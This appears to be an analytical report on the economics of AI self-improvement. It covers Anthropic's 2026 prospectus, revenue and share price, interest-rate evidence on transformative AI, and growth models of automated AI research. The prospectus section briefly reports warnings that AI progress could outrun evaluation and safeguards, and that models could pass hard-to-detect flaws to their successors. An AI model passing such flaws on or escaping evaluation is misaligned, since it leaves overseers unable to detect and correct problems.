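The finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American AI investment will total about $9 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.2% of GDP a year, according to The Indian Express' *AI’s trillion-dollar bet*. To earn a 10% return on that investment, the industry would need annual revenue of about $3.55 trillion by 2032. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, which covers an earlier version of his work, reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI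 and Anthropic, around $100 billion a year, would have to grow by roughly 80% a year. The two companies have recently grown faster than that, but they would need to sustain 80% growth for six years.

FitzGerald estimates the necessary revenue at 6% of American GDP and doubts that customers will ever pay so much. If employers covered the cost entirely by cutting payrolls, American employment would have to fall by more than 10%. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) start from similar spending. Assuming that investors expect at least to break even, they calculate that productivity would soon have to rise by a factor of about 2.7, though the size of the investment does not show that it will.

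Electricity and construction limit spending even when money is available. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to build 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in seven years, more than three times the 57 gigawatts it has now. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Local opposition has had a smaller effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite $85 billion in American data-centre projects cancelled over three years, which is less than the four companies now spend on building worldwide in two months.

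Whitfill and colleagues estimate how slower compute growth would affect AI progress. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, so if compute grows half as fast, METR's time horizon also grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts from 2025, they project that AI will complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend suggested. The model assumes there is no self-sustaining acceleration, so it would be too pessimistic if automated research could make up for a shortage of chips. If the projection is right, AI models would keep their value for longer, but the best one would do less to extend its owner's lead.

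## How do investors and markets price self-improving AI?

Shares in Anthropic, which uses its AI to help build its next AI, began trading on November 19, 2026. Their price mostly reflects what investors expect the company to earn. Interest rates may reveal more about what investors expect for the whole economy, because expecting explosive growth or a catastrophe would change how much people want to save.

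### What Anthropic told its shareholders

A company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

In a close reading of the filing, thezvi describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Both descriptions are in thezvi's words rather than the company's.

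An earlier draft of the prospectus, which Reuters reviewed, also includes the competitive argument. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic wrote that new models drive customer usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. This matches the Red Queen effect in Zhang and Zhang's theory.

Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that managers expect the event. A change between two versions is more informative. Anthropic amended its filing on November 2, three days before METR published its estimate of the speed-up. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company added a passage saying it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated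 progress due to AI. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules, so faster progress could improve Anthropic's models but also delay their release.

Anthropic warned investors about what could go wrong when AI helps to build AI. It said that progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that models could pass on flaws to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. For example, a model that grades its successor's practice answers could pass on its own mistakes, and a later check by a similar model might miss them. Insurers may not be able to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

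Shareholders have little say in how Anthropic handles these risks, and they can't force it to automate research faster or more slowly. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

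Anthropic has already used this freedom. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January to improve safety and security, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.

### Revenue, losses and compute bills

Anthropic's revenue has grown extremely fast, but its compute costs have grown with it. The table combines prospectus figures reported by Rijo, The Indian Express and finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026).

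| Period | Revenue | Compute costs | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | −$8.1 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $5.5 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic gives two main reasons for its return to a loss. It spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. At a 30% discount, multi-year contracts would have saved $1.5 billion, more than enough to cover the loss. The company also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

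Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most of it came from convertible notes, a kind of debt that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed these investors, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The operating loss over the same period was only about $1.3 billion. At the end of September, the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments.

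The compute commitments are a more serious concern. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* adds that the company expects possible payments of another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed price. The rent it pays SpaceX will rise from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

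Anthropic expects to spend $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year. If compute kept taking 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, the company would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year. At the end of October, its sales were running at $81 billion a year. If sales stayed at that rate, they would not cover the commitments alone.

Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and can cut back quickly, but Anthropic can't easily cut its compute bill. So far, customers have increased their spending. Net revenue retention was about 900%, which means existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier.

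### The price since the listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. At that price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion also counting those it may have to issue, for example to employees. The table uses the larger count.

| Date | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offering, November 18 | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
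| Lowest price, late November | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| November 30 | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |
| December 3 | $121 | $2.2 trillion |

Anthropic's share price fell 36% between its highest and lowest points in the first seven trading days, which took about $750 billion off the company's value. Investors are unlikely to have changed their minds that much about AI research in a few days. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026) points instead to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, left and then returned. AI shares fell while he was gone and rallied when he came back.

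Anthropic's shares rose 16% on November 30 despite news coverage of the delay to its next model. Index funds were about to buy the shares, so the rise doesn't show that investors were indifferent to the delay.

The price may also be unusually sensitive because few shares are available. The shares sold in the offering are about 5% of the larger share count. Most earlier investors can't sell for up to 180 days, though the rules allow about 3.6 billion shares to be sold sooner. An early investor who thinks the price is too high may therefore be unable to sell.

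### OpenAI and the research start-ups

OpenAI is still private, so investors set its valuation in funding rounds. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Techzine's *Claude's creator Anthropic overtakes OpenAI at the IPO game*. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and a much smaller loss. Part of the revenue gap exists because Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full.

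Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year and had barely changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

In May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 21 times its annual revenue at the time. By December 3, the multiple was about 27. OpenAI's March valuation is 17 times its November revenue, but a new funding round could give a very different figure. Investors probably care more about revenue growth and losses than about targets for automating research, since OpenAI has set more specific targets than Anthropic but has a lower multiple.

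Start-ups that aim to automate AI development have little revenue, so investors bet on the idea and the founders. Ricursive Intelligence raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, had led the work on AlphaChip, a Google system that lays out computer chips. They want AI to design better chips, which would then be used to train better AI.

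Recursive Superintelligence, co-founded by the AI researcher Richard Socher, aims to automate AI research. It raised at least $500 million in the spring of 2026 at a valuation of more than $4 billion, before it had a product on the market.

These are large sums for new companies, but investors don't need much confidence in self-improving AI to justify them. If a start-up has a 4% chance of being worth $100 billion and is otherwise worthless, its expected value is $4 billion, before allowing for the years investors have to wait.

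### Buyers and sceptics

The case for buying Anthropic's shares rests mostly on sales. In *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Moran (2026) reports that Gavin Ezekowitz, chief investment officer of BFA Global Investors, expects the company to win a large part of the AI market. Ezekowitz thinks investors are moving on from paying for compute at any cost and will start to value what the compute achieves. thezvi is also optimistic and considers Anthropic profitable by the measures that matter most.

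Of the analysts who cover the shares, twelve recommend buying and two recommend holding, with an average target price of about $150. But Wedbush's target is $120 and Arete Research's is $300, while Morningstar puts the fair value at $92. If experienced analysts' estimates can differ by a factor of three, the market price can't be a precise measure of anything about AI research.

The doubters have different complaints. Talley Leger, chief market strategist at The Wealth Consulting Group, likes Anthropic's business but not the price. In The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Leger notes that small investors who buy popular technology shares on their first day tend to do worse than the market over three years. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX thinks some buyers may simply be afraid of missing out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and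 longtime critic of the AI industry, sees no chance that Anthropic will meet its financial projections, according to thezvi.

In June, PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, was concerned that Anthropic depended on a few suppliers, and wanted to see a credible plan for using several after 2029. This dependence matters more if AI takes over research, because a company's own staff can't then make up for lost chips as easily.

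Other sceptics doubt self-improvement itself rather than the business. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, shares Lorica's concern that gains on tasks a program can check may not carry over to other work. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but were poor at choosing hypotheses and at starting over when an approach failed.

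This is a good argument against expecting fully automated research soon. It is weaker against the speed-up METR measured, because people were still choosing the questions. It also gives investors little reason to sell, because a company could earn enormous profits from checkable work such as coding without ever automating the rest of its research.

### What the share price implies

A rough calculation shows how much Anthropic needs to earn to justify its price. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends for five years. The company's value must then rise from $2.2 trillion to about $3.5 trillion. If its shares sell for 25 times annual profit by then, Anthropic needs an annual profit of roughly $140 billion. If profit is a quarter of revenue, it needs about $570 billion in revenue, seven times the October level.

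Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 48% a year for five years. This is very ambitious for a company of its size, and competition could easily prevent it. But it is far below Anthropic's recent growth rate and doesn't require AI progress to keep speeding itself up. Ordinary improvements could be enough if they lead many businesses to use more AI.

The same price is also consistent with a small chance of a much higher value. If investors see a 10% chance that Anthropic will be worth $20 trillion and a 90% chance that it will be worth $200 billion, in today's money, the expected value is again about $2.2 trillion, so the price alone isn't enough to infer both the size of the possible payoff and its probability.

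Self-sustaining acceleration could even hurt shareholders. Models would lose their value sooner, rivals might catch up, governments might intervene, and most of the benefit could go to customers through lower prices. So the share price shows that investors expect large profits, but it isn't much evidence of whether they expect an intelligence explosion.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

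The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. A standard economic rule connects it to growth:

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) measures impatience, and g is the expected growth rate of people's spending. The constant γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. At γ = 1, someone who is twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and at γ = 2, a quarter as much.

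People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, since they will need the money less later. They may prefer to borrow and spend some of their future income now. With fewer people willing to lend and more wanting to borrow, interest rates rise.

Suppose impatience is 1% a year and γ is 1. With growth of 1.5% a year, the real rate is 2.5%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. If γ is 2, 30% growth implies a rate of 61%.

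In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish use this reasoning to ask what markets expect from AI. They add that the prospect of human extinction would also raise rates, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. A 1% annual risk of extinction has the same effect as people discounting the future by an extra percentage point a year. Investors should therefore push long-term rates up whether they expect AI to go very well or very badly.

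*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes a similar argument. It suggests that AI able to replace human minds and bodies could easily raise world output tenfold. If that took 20 years, growth would average about 12% a year, and the rule above would give a real interest rate of 13%. Since rates were far lower, the paper concludes that investors thought such AI was unlikely by 2043.

### How much belief would show up in rates?

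That conclusion is reasonable if the alternative is that investors are nearly certain of a boom. Rates respond much less to a moderate probability.

At a real interest rate of 2.5%, a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years is worth about $47 today. If annual growth instead jumps to 30% after ten years, people will be so rich when the bond pays out that the $100 is worth only about 16 cents to them today. Investors who give this boom a probability of 20% should pay 80% of $47 plus 20% of 16 cents, or about $38. At that price, the bond yields 3.2%, only 0.7 percentage points more than if investors expected no boom.

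The table repeats this calculation for other probabilities. It also shows a ten-year bond when the boom would begin in five years.

| Probability of the boom | Ten-year real rate, boom in 5 years | 30-year real rate, boom in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 16.8% | 21.5% |

A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years would have almost the same effect on the 30-year interest rate as a 20% chance of the boom, because a 30-year bond would be nearly worthless to investors in both cases.

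The US government's 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded roughly 2.5% in early 2026, up from below zero in late 2021. Most of the increase came in 2022, when central banks raised rates to fight inflation, and largely before the release of ChatGPT. Similar bonds yielded about 4% around 2000, when hardly anyone was trading them because of AI.

Yields on these bonds have therefore moved by several percentage points for other reasons, so an effect of 0.7 points is very hard to detect. But there is fairly strong evidence that confidence in a near-term boom is not widespread. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's prediction that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. If most bond investors believed this and expected explosive growth soon after, ten-year real rates should be much higher than they have been.

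Patel's prediction and the forecasts of fully automated AI research by 2027 or 2028 could still be correct. Bond investors might be wrong, or they might accept the dates but doubt that growth will follow.

### Tests with bond prices

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found, using data from several countries, that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. But none of these countries grew at anywhere near 30% a year, so this relationship may be different in a boom of that size.

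Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied AI more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect explosive growth.

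In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the falls mean that investors either lowered their forecasts of growth or saw extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. That would make sense if the new AI models were less impressive than investors had expected, since markets react only to surprises. But there were few major releases in those two years, and much other news affects bonds over several weeks. The study also ends before AI began to write most of the code at leading companies, so it can't show how investors reacted to the evidence from 2026.

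Higher interest rates would not be clear evidence either, because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and this could raise rates even if lenders expected AI to be only moderately useful. To tell the difference, economists would need to know whether people were also saving less because they expected to be much richer.

### Objections to the interest-rate argument

A few people who firmly expect explosive growth can't move interest rates much on their own. Pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds because they have to make payments decades from now, whatever they think about AI. People who expect explosive growth can bet against those bonds, but if the real rate falls by half a percentage point, they lose about 16% on a 30-year bond of the kind described above. They can buy AI shares instead, which may be why they influence Anthropic's price more than they influence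 bond yields.

The gains from AI may also go to a small number of owners. The rule depends on how fast investors expect their own spending to grow, not on how fast they expect the whole economy to grow. Someone who expects AI to halve their income over ten years expects it to grow by about −7% a year. With the same impatience and γ = 1, that person would be willing to lend at a real rate of −6%. If many workers saved more because they feared losing their jobs, their saving could offset borrowing by AI owners. Low interest rates might then reflect fear of inequality rather than doubt about the technology.

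Investors who correctly predict the most extreme outcomes may not profit from them. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Money might also matter much less in a world of extreme abundance. A trader who bets on higher interest rates therefore needs other investors to reach the same view while the profit is still worth having.

This is a strong objection to relying on speculators, but people don't need to speculate to affect interest rates. Someone who expects either disaster or great wealth can stop saving for retirement and spend the money on a holiday instead. If millions of people did this, rates would rise.

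## Could automated AI research cause explosive economic growth?

For the economy to grow 30% a year, AI would have to speed up much besides its own development. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how gains in software, chips and ordinary output reinforce each other. In this model, automating AI research can make economic growth explosive even if better software alone could not keep AI progress accelerating.

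### How the loops connect

In the model, each area of research has its own version of Jones's equation, with its own return to research. The main areas are AI software, computing hardware, and the technology that the rest of the economy uses. In each area, AI does some of the research tasks and people do the rest.

The areas are connected because they all use AI workers, meaning AI systems that do work a person could do. Better software lets each chip run more AI workers, and better hardware gives the economy more computing power for the same money. An advance in chip design therefore also speeds up research on software, and vice versa, an effect called the technological channel.

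In the economic channel, AI workers raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers. This channel is weak in an ordinary economy. Higher output pays for more machines, but each extra machine adds less because the number of people doesn't grow too. Once AI can do some of people's work, spending on chips can also increase the supply of labour.

Growth becomes explosive if the two channels together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In money terms, each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually bring back more than a dollar of output.

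### A two-sector example

Suppose AI does all software research, where the return is 0.8, and 5% of hardware research, where the return is 5. A 1% improvement in either technology gives the economy 1% more AI workers. Those workers eventually improve software by 0.8% and hardware by 0.25% (5% of 5%).

| Eventual gain in | From 1% better software | From 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.8% | 0.8% |
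| Hardware | 0.25% | 0.25% |

These four numbers form a matrix, and growth is explosive if its largest eigenvalue is above one. The largest eigenvalue is the factor by which improvements multiply with each trip around the loops. For this matrix, the eigenvalues x solve

(0.8 − x) × (0.25 − x) − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0

This simplifies to x² − 1.05x = 0, so the eigenvalues are 0 and 1.05. A first gain of 1% leads to 1.05% more AI workers, then 1.10%, then 1.16%, and progress accelerates. Progress would not accelerate in either sector alone, since 0.8 and 0.25 are both below one. If AI did only 3% of hardware research, the eigenvalue would be 0.95 and the gains would fade.

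Adding the rest of the economy makes the matrix larger but not much harder to use. In a simplified version of the model, the largest eigenvalue is again a sum:

strength = r_S × a_S + r_H × a_H + (r_G / ℓ) × a_G + a_Y

The four values of a are AI's share of the work in software research (S), hardware research (H), other research (G) and the production of goods and services (Y). The values of r are the returns to research, and ℓ is labour's share of national income. The third term is divided by ℓ because a more productive economy also accumulates more machines. If ℓ is two thirds, 1% higher productivity eventually raises output by 1.5%.

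### Thirteen percent of everything

Davidson and colleagues took their returns from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb's work on research productivity and from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' work on language models. Similar round figures are 1 for software, 5 for hardware and one third for other technology. With these figures, if AI does the same share of the work everywhere, the strength is 7.5 times that share (1 + 5 + 0.5 + 1), so it exceeds one when the share is above 13.3%.

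In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report almost the same threshold, 13%. They also find that as AI does more of the work, growth rises slowly at first and then very steeply. The economy's long-run growth rate doubles when AI does 8% of the work, which is already most of the way to the threshold. In the simplified version, long-run growth doubles at 7%, is 3.6 times as fast at 10%, and is almost nine times as fast at 12%.

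Most of the 7.5 comes from hardware. The efficiency of chips has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce behind it, according to Trammell and Korinek. At that return, each doubling of efficiency requires only about 15% more research effort than the last to keep up the pace. Automating 1% of chip research therefore adds as much to the sum as automating 5% of production or 10% of research outside computing. (The summary puts the advantage over production at about ten times, which is more than these round figures imply.)

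The return of 5 assumes that chip research did not benefit from advances in other industries. If chipmakers owed part of their progress to better lasers, chemicals or software from elsewhere, the return to chip research alone would be below 5.

### A singularity within six years

In the main simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the date at which output becomes infinite, within six years. This date is best read as the time by which growth would have become too fast for the model to apply.

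The next table uses the simplified sum to show which assumptions matter. The middle column gives the threshold when AI does the same share of the work everywhere. The last column gives the strength of the loops using the simulation's automated shares.

| Returns to research | Share of all work AI must do | Strength with all software research and 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Software 1, hardware 5, other ⅓ | 13% | 1.33 |
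| Hardware 2 instead of 5 | 22% | 1.18 |
| Software 2 instead of 1 | 12% | 2.33 |
| Software 0.5 instead of 1 | 14% | 0.83 |
| All three ⅓ | 46% | 0.43 |

Software barely affects the 13% threshold but strongly affects the simulated singularity. The simulation produces no explosion when the software return is 0.5, the low end of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware.

If AI did all software research and nothing else, the single-sector condition would apply, and a return of 1 would be exactly at the threshold. The extra 5% elsewhere lowers the required return on software research from 1 to about 0.68, and hardware research accounts for three quarters of that reduction. The result therefore requires some progress in automating chip design, but AI doesn't have to automate much of the wider economy first.

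The strength also determines how soon an explosion would come. Suppose the whole loop ran as quickly as software research, with a first doubling in eight months and β = 1 in Jones's equation. Infinitely many doublings would take 3.3 years at a strength of 1.33, 10 years at 1.1, and almost a century at 1.01. Slower chip research would lengthen all these times. Davidson and colleagues also warn that an economy just above the threshold could grow for many decades before anything dramatic happened.

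### Tasks that only people can do

The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which rules out severe bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and also test lower elasticities.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI does 20% of the tasks, and every task starts with the same amount of labour, whether AI or people do it. At first, 1% more AI workers raises output by 0.2%. Once there are ten times as many AI workers, another 1% raises output by only 0.024%, because the tasks still done by people limit output. The feedback loops would therefore weaken long before output exploded.

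AI can avoid this by learning new tasks quickly enough. To keep the effect at 0.2% in this example, AI must do 44% of the tasks when there are ten times as many AI workers, 71% when there are a hundred times as many, and 89% when there are a thousand times as many. Davidson and colleagues conclude that automation can preserve explosive growth if it happens fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the same kind of limit for AI research alone.

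This answers the objection in theory, but it makes the 13% figure much less useful as a warning sign. At a low elasticity, an economy could pass 13% and grow faster for a while without an explosion, unless automation kept speeding up.

### Earlier models with weaker loops

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) examines what happens when AI takes over research tasks step by step. In its model, people produce all goods and services, using ideas that both people and machines help to find. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below one.

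If AI takes over some research tasks and then stops, the economy gets a one-time boost and returns to its old growth rate. If AI keeps taking over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth settles at a higher rate. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1, automating 1% of the remaining research tasks each year would add about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. Growth doesn't explode at this steady pace, even though people's share of the tasks approaches zero. An explosion would require the pace to increase along with the number of AI workers.

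If AI does all the research, the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that output becomes infinite in finite time if φ, the parameter that captures this, is above zero, which in their equation is equivalent to a return to research above one. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β implies that φ is about −2.1, far below the threshold. AI might be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge, but Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that better researchers do not increase the number of ideas left to discover.

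An explosion can also occur before AI does all the work, provided the elasticity is one. The condition is

(share of research that AI does × return to research) / (share of production that people do) > 1

If the return is one third and machines contribute the usual third of production, automating all research gives a strength of only 0.5. Machines would have to contribute more than two thirds of production for the strength to exceed one. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) reports that Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the original proof of this condition. In December 2025, Jones asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for a proof and received a more elegant one.

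Trammell and Korinek use the same return and come to a similar conclusion. They calculate that automating research alone would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one third to one half of the population growth rate. If the population grew 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

They still expect a period of much faster growth. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about as many virtual researchers as there are human researchers in the world. The capacity of those chips has doubled about every ten months. Spending on information-processing equipment is still below 2% of US GDP, so it has room to grow. The boom could become permanent if the virtual researchers used it to find ways to automate production.

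### Why the results differ

Korinek is an author of both papers, and Trammell and Korinek describe the network model as a generalisation of their own condition. The results differ mostly because the papers use different returns to research. One third is an average for the whole economy, including research on farming, medicine and cars as well as computers. In the network model, AI first takes over the areas where research has had the highest returns. The last row of the earlier table shows the effect of using the average instead. If every area had a return of one third, automating all software research and 5% of everything else would give a strength of 0.43.

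The models also differ in how technology increases research effort. In Trammell and Korinek's basic case, a better technology has to raise output before the economy can afford more machines for research. In the network model, software and hardware differ from other technologies because they can increase research effort without first raising output. Better software, for example, lets companies run more AI researchers on chips they already own.

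Trammell and Korinek discuss several reasons why the average return might rise after automation. As research has grown, it has drawn in less able people, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are. With AI, a company can copy its best researcher. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) correct for the decline in researchers' average ability and put the return at about three fifths, which would raise the strength of fully automated research from 0.5 to 0.9. Large AI systems might also share information more easily than separate people, or combine more ideas at once.

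Automating production has a more predictable effect. If machines can do all production, they can also build more machines, so the labour force can grow as fast as people are willing to invest. In Trammell and Korinek's model, adding automated research leads to explosive growth however quickly ideas get harder to find. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reaches the same result for standard growth models generally, and argues that the result should be taken seriously because these models fit the historical record fairly well.

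Scarce natural resources would slow the process but might not stop it until much later. Land and other resources receive less than 5% of income today. Trammell and Korinek calculate that even if this share stayed at 5% and research continued at its old pace, automating production would raise the growth rate more than tenfold.

### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, distinguishes three feedback loops that differ in speed and strength. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chips and chip factories.

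A new algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as it works, but a new chip must first be manufactured, and expanding production means building factories and power plants. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the software loop could transform AI within a few months, while the other loops might take five to 20 years. The strengths in the table come from the simplified sum.

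| Loop | Strength if AI did all the work | Time to have a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1 | A few months |
| Chip design | About 5 | Five to 20 years |
| Chip production | 1, before any technological progress | Five to 20 years |

The software loop is therefore both the fastest and the most likely to fall short. Using the simulation described earlier, Davidson and Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that software alone would produce a large acceleration. If it doesn't, the chip loops are a second route to explosive growth. The strength of 1 for chip production means that machines could multiply at a steady rate with today's technology, and any continuing technological progress would make that growth accelerate. But this route requires robots to do the mining, construction and manufacturing, and automated AI research doesn't provide those robots by itself.

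The loops could also follow one another. A burst of software progress might end after a year or two but produce AI capable enough to automate chip design. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a similar sequence with superintelligent AI. Its effect on output would be modest if it could only think, since production also requires physical work, but very large if it could invent better ways to do that work.

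### Is the calibration too optimistic?

The sum above treats research as the work of people and AI, and leaves out experimental compute. Suppose experiments make up half of software research effort, with an elasticity of one. Better software then adds only half as much to research, because it supplies researchers but no extra chips for their experiments. Better chips help with both. With a software return of one, and hardware and output combined into a single sector, the simulation's assumptions give this matrix:

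| Eventual gain in | From 1% better software | From 1% more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5% | 1% |
| Computing power | 0.325% | 0.325% |

The largest eigenvalue is 0.99, just below the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. Raising the software return to 1.1 increases the eigenvalue to 1.05, and growth explodes again. A shortage of experimental compute is therefore less of an obstacle here than when the number of chips is fixed, where the software return would have to exceed two. But the shortage still lowers the eigenvalue from well above the threshold to almost exactly on it, and the eigenvalue would fall further below the threshold if thinking could not replace experiments so easily.

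Progress might also need data that only a working economy generates. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI systems may have to learn from what people and businesses do, as they learned from text on the internet. Even a million virtual researchers would then soon have to wait for new data, and software could not advance far ahead of economic output.

Another objection is that only so many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models are implausible because they let each doubling of research effort speed up progress by the same proportion, without limit. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times. Davidson and colleagues'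 model is of this kind, so the objection applies to it too.

Trammell extends the usual equation to include "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let more researchers work together usefully, such as Anthropic's teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as quickly as the research workforce grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

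AI researchers can share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. The gain might last through several years of rapid progress. The objection therefore weakens the case for a precise timeline, such as six years, more than the case for a technological explosion, which Trammell still considers probable.

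*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that output can become infinite by a certain date only if the time taken by each trip around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. If every trip took at least a month, AI capability could still grow faster than exponentially, but it would never reach a singularity. The difference might not matter for quite some time to people living through such growth.

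Companies also have less reason to pay for research when innovations become obsolete sooner. In one of Aghion, Jones and Jones's models, each innovation has a first step that machines can do and a second that requires people. As the first step gets faster, the reward for the second falls towards zero, and growth slows. Governments or companies with other motives could still fund research, but the economic channel in the network model works only if someone keeps investing the extra income in research and chips.

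Davidson and colleagues say their result describes what is possible, and they list physical limits on building compute among the things that could delay explosive growth. Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that would benefit from such growth, though he did the research while at the University of Virginia.

Fairly cheap experiments could provide some of the missing numbers. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model faster, for a fixed period. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show how many agents a project can use. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that number can grow.

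## Why might the rest of the economy speed up less than AI?

The 13% threshold for explosive growth is based on the assumption that plentiful AI labour can largely make up for a shortage of human labour. Charles Jones (2026) assumes the opposite in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones expects AI to transform the economy eventually, but thinks of production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth speeds up a lot only after AI has taken over the vast majority of tasks.

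### When some tasks become free

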